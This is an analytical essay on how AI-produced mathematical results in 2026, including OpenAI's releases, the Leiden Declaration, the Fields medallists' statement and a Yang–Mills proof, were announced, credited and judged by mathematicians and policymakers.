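OpenAI went furthest beyond its evidence when it explained why the result matters "beyond mathematics". It wrote that if a model can keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant ideas and produce work that survives expert scrutiny, those abilities are also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, but many readers will take it to mean that the model already has these abilities in those subjects. The announcement reports no tests in any of them.

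The proof shows that the model has these abilities in mathematics. OpenAI calls mathematics a particularly clear testbed because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. A medical argument can be coherent and still be wrong because a drug does not act as assumed. Finding that out takes an experiment, and the unit distance proof does not show how well the model would design or interpret one.

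OpenAI's one argument for generality is that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. A general-purpose model's success is better evidence of general ability than a specialized theorem prover's. But a general-purpose model may still have had an enormous amount of mathematical training, as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*' drafters noted, and OpenAI did not say how much this one had. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a July essay that takes the disproof into account, still calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled".

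In the announcement, OpenAI also predicted that AI would soon take "a very serious role in the creative parts of research", above all in AI research. A proof about points in the plane was weak evidence for this, but the prediction has held up fairly well. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

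OpenAI measured its own work here, and it cautions that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its figures for coding and experiments. It also says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so the forecast about the creative parts was further from coming true than the rest. Still, an official who dismissed the whole passage as hype in May would have been badly prepared for September.

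### What counts against the charge of hype

OpenAI's conduct in May was much better than in October 2025, when Weil announced ten "solutions" that GPT-5 had found in the literature. Live in the Future (2026) points out that Bloom, who had called that announcement a misrepresentation, co-wrote the companion paper seven months later. Anyone who doubted the company could read the proof and the opinions of nine named specialists on the same day.

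OpenAI also included some of the specialists' reservations in its own text, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to impress. It quoted Bloom's "moderated yes" on whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new. It also said that future research would still depend on human judgment and that expertise would become more valuable.

Harris is less satisfied with the companion paper. In *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, he complains that the paper's nine authors "unaccountably missed the opportunity" to address the public's urgent concerns about AI. The complaint is a little unfair to Wang, who asked whether mathematicians had agreed to let companies profit from their papers, and to Wood, who warned about the false proofs that readers never hear about. But most of the paper is about mathematics, and it was not written for officials who want to know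 what the result means for medicine or defence.

### Publicity without a press office

Price's proof reached the public through Bloom's website and then through journalists. Price and Barreto had some links to the industry, but no company chose the problem, timed the announcement or wrote the first account of the proof. The Declaration's argument about commercial incentives therefore hardly applies to this case.

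The Leiden Declaration's advice to policymakers still applies, because it also warns against relying on "popular reporting of mathematical results". An official who read only that an amateur had solved a 60-year-old problem with ChatGPT might conclude that anyone with a subscription can now do mathematical research. The better articles described how much Barreto, Lichtman and Tao had contributed, but most headlines did not.

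The Declaration's warning about plausible but incorrect proofs also applies to Price, even though the proof was correct, because Price could not have told if it was wrong. If the model had made a subtle mistake, Price would still have posted the proof on the website, and somebody else would have had to find the error. The proof was checked because the website's readers included people who knew the problem, and because Barreto soon obtained a Lean version.

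The eight-author paper that followed discloses its AI use in detail and comes close to what the Declaration later asked of mathematicians. The paper, which grew out of an amateur's prompt, gives a fuller account of who did what than OpenAI gave for its disproof, although OpenAI had far more resources and had planned its announcement.

### Does playing AI down mislead policymakers more?

Mathematicians' criticism of the Declaration has been fairly mild. The European Mathematical Society wanted more attention to the opportunities AI may create, and Gowers, who has not signed, thinks convincing but false proofs have become less of a problem. The Declaration's endorsers work in very different ways. According to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze works without AI and tries to avoid reading AI-generated text. Buzzard,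 who has spent years promoting computer-checked proof, called the document "well-thought-through".

A more serious objection is that officials are already too slow to take AI seriously, and that "Don't believe the hype" encourages them to wait. People who follow AI closely have made the case for urgency, though mostly in response to the results rather than the Declaration. When OpenAI released ten more results in August, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that everyone in the world would soon be able to use the same model for any problem in their lives, which he was still struggling to grasp. Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark, adds that "approximately zero people" understand what it means.

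The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to developing superintelligent AI, responded to the unit distance proof before the Declaration appeared. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* cites measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, an Anthropic project to secure critical software, and OpenAI's targets for automating AI research. This evidence avoids the Declaration's objection about mathematics because it directly concerns other abilities, such as programming, and doesn't depend on skill at proofs carrying over to them.

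Well-informed people did underestimate AI in 2026. A Quanta Magazine reporter who began a feature on AI and mathematics in the autumn of 2025 admits expecting a limited impact, partly because AI tends to make things up. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". At the time, Claude had attempted but not proved the Riemann hypothesis. By late November, Alpöge had proved it with Claude's help, and AI had also proved local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP. The essay had acknowledged the "stunning" results so far, but government plans based on its comparison would have been out of date by the end of the year.

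The Declaration offers a partial answer. It tells policymakers to consult experts, which does not mean assuming that AI is weak. Portegies told Cursor that exaggeration "creates misplaced confidence in what AI is currently capable of", which is dangerous when a hospital or an army is deciding whether to rely on a system. Harris hopes the Declaration will also affect investors. If the industry has been using mathematicians' word to reassure them, he writes, the Declaration's most important effect may be to give them "one more reason to be nervous".

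Each side is right about a different mistake. A hospital that trusts an AI system too early can harm its patients, and a government that expects too little of AI may have no rules ready when it needs them. Mathematicians can help prevent the first mistake because they know what a theorem shows and what it leaves open. They have been much less reliable at predicting what AI will prove next, so an official who wants a forecast should also ask people who measure AI progress. The Declaration's text allows this by recommending experts "including mathematicians", but its heading warns only against expecting too much.

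The Declaration and MIRI disagree about the hype but could support some of the same laws. The Declaration calls for much more public oversight of the industry because of military uses, surveillance, misinformation and environmental harm. These are reasons to regulate AI whether or not it can do everything its makers claim. MIRI wants controls because it expects AI to become extremely capable.

### Citations in August and a race in September

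OpenAI's next large release is a better example of what the Declaration warns about than the one in May. On 1 August, the company published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, they included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and solutions to three Erdős problems. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, but did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

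Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, noticed that the announcement made a "nod" to the Declaration and its citation standards. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) argues that OpenAI fell seriously short of those standards. Other mathematicians also objected, and Howlett reported their complaints on 6 August in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The Declaration had evidently influenced OpenAI's statements within two months, though these critics saw less effect on its conduct.

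OpenAI's models are so good at searching the literature, as GPT-5's finds in 2025 showed, that the company can hardly claim the relevant papers were too hard to find. The August dispute therefore strengthens the Declaration's warning about attribution and suggests that poor citation is partly due to a lack of effort.

A dispute about unpublished work followed on 8 September, when OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related research. According to Buckmaster, whom Willison quotes, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only days before, after information about his and Alpöge's work had reached the company. The two had been putting all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those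 sessions and says he got no answer.

OpenAI says it did not access the pair's specific user data, according to Axios. Buckmaster also alleges that an OpenAI researcher pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because he works for a competitor. These are one side's allegations, and the result does not depend on them. But the timing fits the Declaration's phrase "market timelines" much better than the timing of the unit distance announcement did. In May, OpenAI took about two weeks to have a proof checked and had no known rival. In September, it started work on a Millennium Prize problem after hearing that a competitor might be close.

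The attribution problem also differs from the one the Declaration describes, in which models absorb published papers and fail to cite them. Buckmaster complains that a company may learn what its own customers are working on, through rumour or through their data, and then solve the problem first. Rules about citing published work would not prevent this.

### The Fields medallists' statement

On Friday 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a group of Fields medallists published a statement about AI and mathematics. The next day, Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026) put their number at 24. Two days later, Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* put it at 25.

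The statement describes a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. The medallists write that mathematicians try to advance people's "conceptual understanding and insight" as well as solve problems. They fear that the "mass production" of AI-generated proofs will endanger the human culture that makes this possible.

This is a different worry from the one about hype. The Declaration warns that companies overstate what their products can do, but the medallists would have little to fear if those products could not prove important theorems. Their statement weakens the case for doubting AI's mathematical ability and strengthens the Declaration's warnings about the autonomy of mathematics and the loss of understanding. Those warnings take up more of the Declaration than hype does, but they got much less attention in June.

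The medallists also present mathematics as a test case, with its troubles forming part of "broader alignment issues" that affect other sciences, creative professions and society as a whole. (In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) This is compatible with the Declaration's advice not to generalize from mathematics, which concerns what AI can do. The medallists are generalizing about how companies behave when AI can do a profession's work, and that does not require a model that is good at proofs to be good at everything else.

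Terence Tao's signature drew particular attention. He had appeared in OpenAI's promotional video a few months earlier, to Harris's regret. Howlett reports that Tao now called the video "that infamous advertisement" and wrote that the situation had become much worse, with companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. In a New Scientist interview quoted by Math Scholar, Tao says that technology companies "tried to redefine what our profession is", and that mathematicians should overhaul their culture and practices by the end of the year.

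Tao had used AI in his own research and praised it in public, so his change of view is hard to attribute to professional pride or ignorance of the technology. He objected to the companies' conduct. He also found AI proofs frustrating to read, because a model may spend pages on something obvious and then compress the hardest part into a few sentences.

In the same week, some mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been planning before the Navier–Stokes news. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that a feeling had been building for some time that the relationship between mathematics and AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted". As with the Declaration, the latest announcement drew attention to an effort already under way.

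### OpenAI's new release rules

OpenAI responded by asking mathematicians for advice. On 21 September, it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with an independent group on how to review and communicate results. The company said it had begun training a new model on 28 August and that the model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians.

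When OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, it said it had drawn on an advisory group's recommendations. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with procedures for revising papers and correcting citations, and promises better citations and exposition. But the group had first asked laboratories to stop testing their own models on hard mathematical problems, according to *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article. OpenAI had not done that. The group left it to the mathematical community to judge how well the company had followed its advice.

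The release also suggested a lower success rate for the model than OpenAI had announced earlier. Leech and colleagues note that the earlier rate was 45%, whereas 372 results from about 4,000 problems is about 9%. The two figures may come from very different collections of problems. Even so, anyone who had seen only the 45% figure would have expected far too much of the model, which is why the missing count of failures in May mattered.

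Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. Another case in Liu's paper is more worrying. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer, and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro then repaired the proof. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated the repaired proof. The Declaration's warning about plausible but incorrect arguments was therefore still relevant in the autumn, although in this case another automated tool caught the mistakes.

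The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release in a statement that said, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange identities. Aaronson thinks that mathematicians and computer scientists should press AI companies to behave better, but also that the new results are real progress. His position is close to Martin's in June, and it avoids the mistake of using criticism of a company as a reason to belittle a theorem.

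The Declaration's doubt about general reasoning remained the hardest to settle from mathematical results alone. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, writes that the system could be a real step toward artificial general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever". He says outsiders had "zero idea" how far its success would extend beyond mathematics because they didn't know how OpenAI had trained the model. This is a fair description of what the 372 theorems can show by themselves, but it is too strong if it includes evidence from other subjects, since one can test a model on other tasks without knowing how it works.

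### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced its proof of local smoothing along with results in computer science and physics. It now described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that still had to become scientific understanding. It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to study the results, and the experts recommended a different release strategy for each of the three subjects.

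This comes close to accepting the Declaration's argument that an announcement cannot replace evaluation by specialists. It also leaves outside experts to do much of the explaining, which Tao had found to be the slow part even for the short proof of Problem 1196. It did not end the complaints about disclosure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), published on 5 November, had a subtitle saying the company's lack of transparency was "still causing problems".

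The physics result tested the new approach. OpenAI's model had proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November, a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. But writing for the committee in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that the earlier human work on which the proof rests had not received proper credit. In May, Wood had similarly accepted the proof in the unit distance paper but objected to its missing references.
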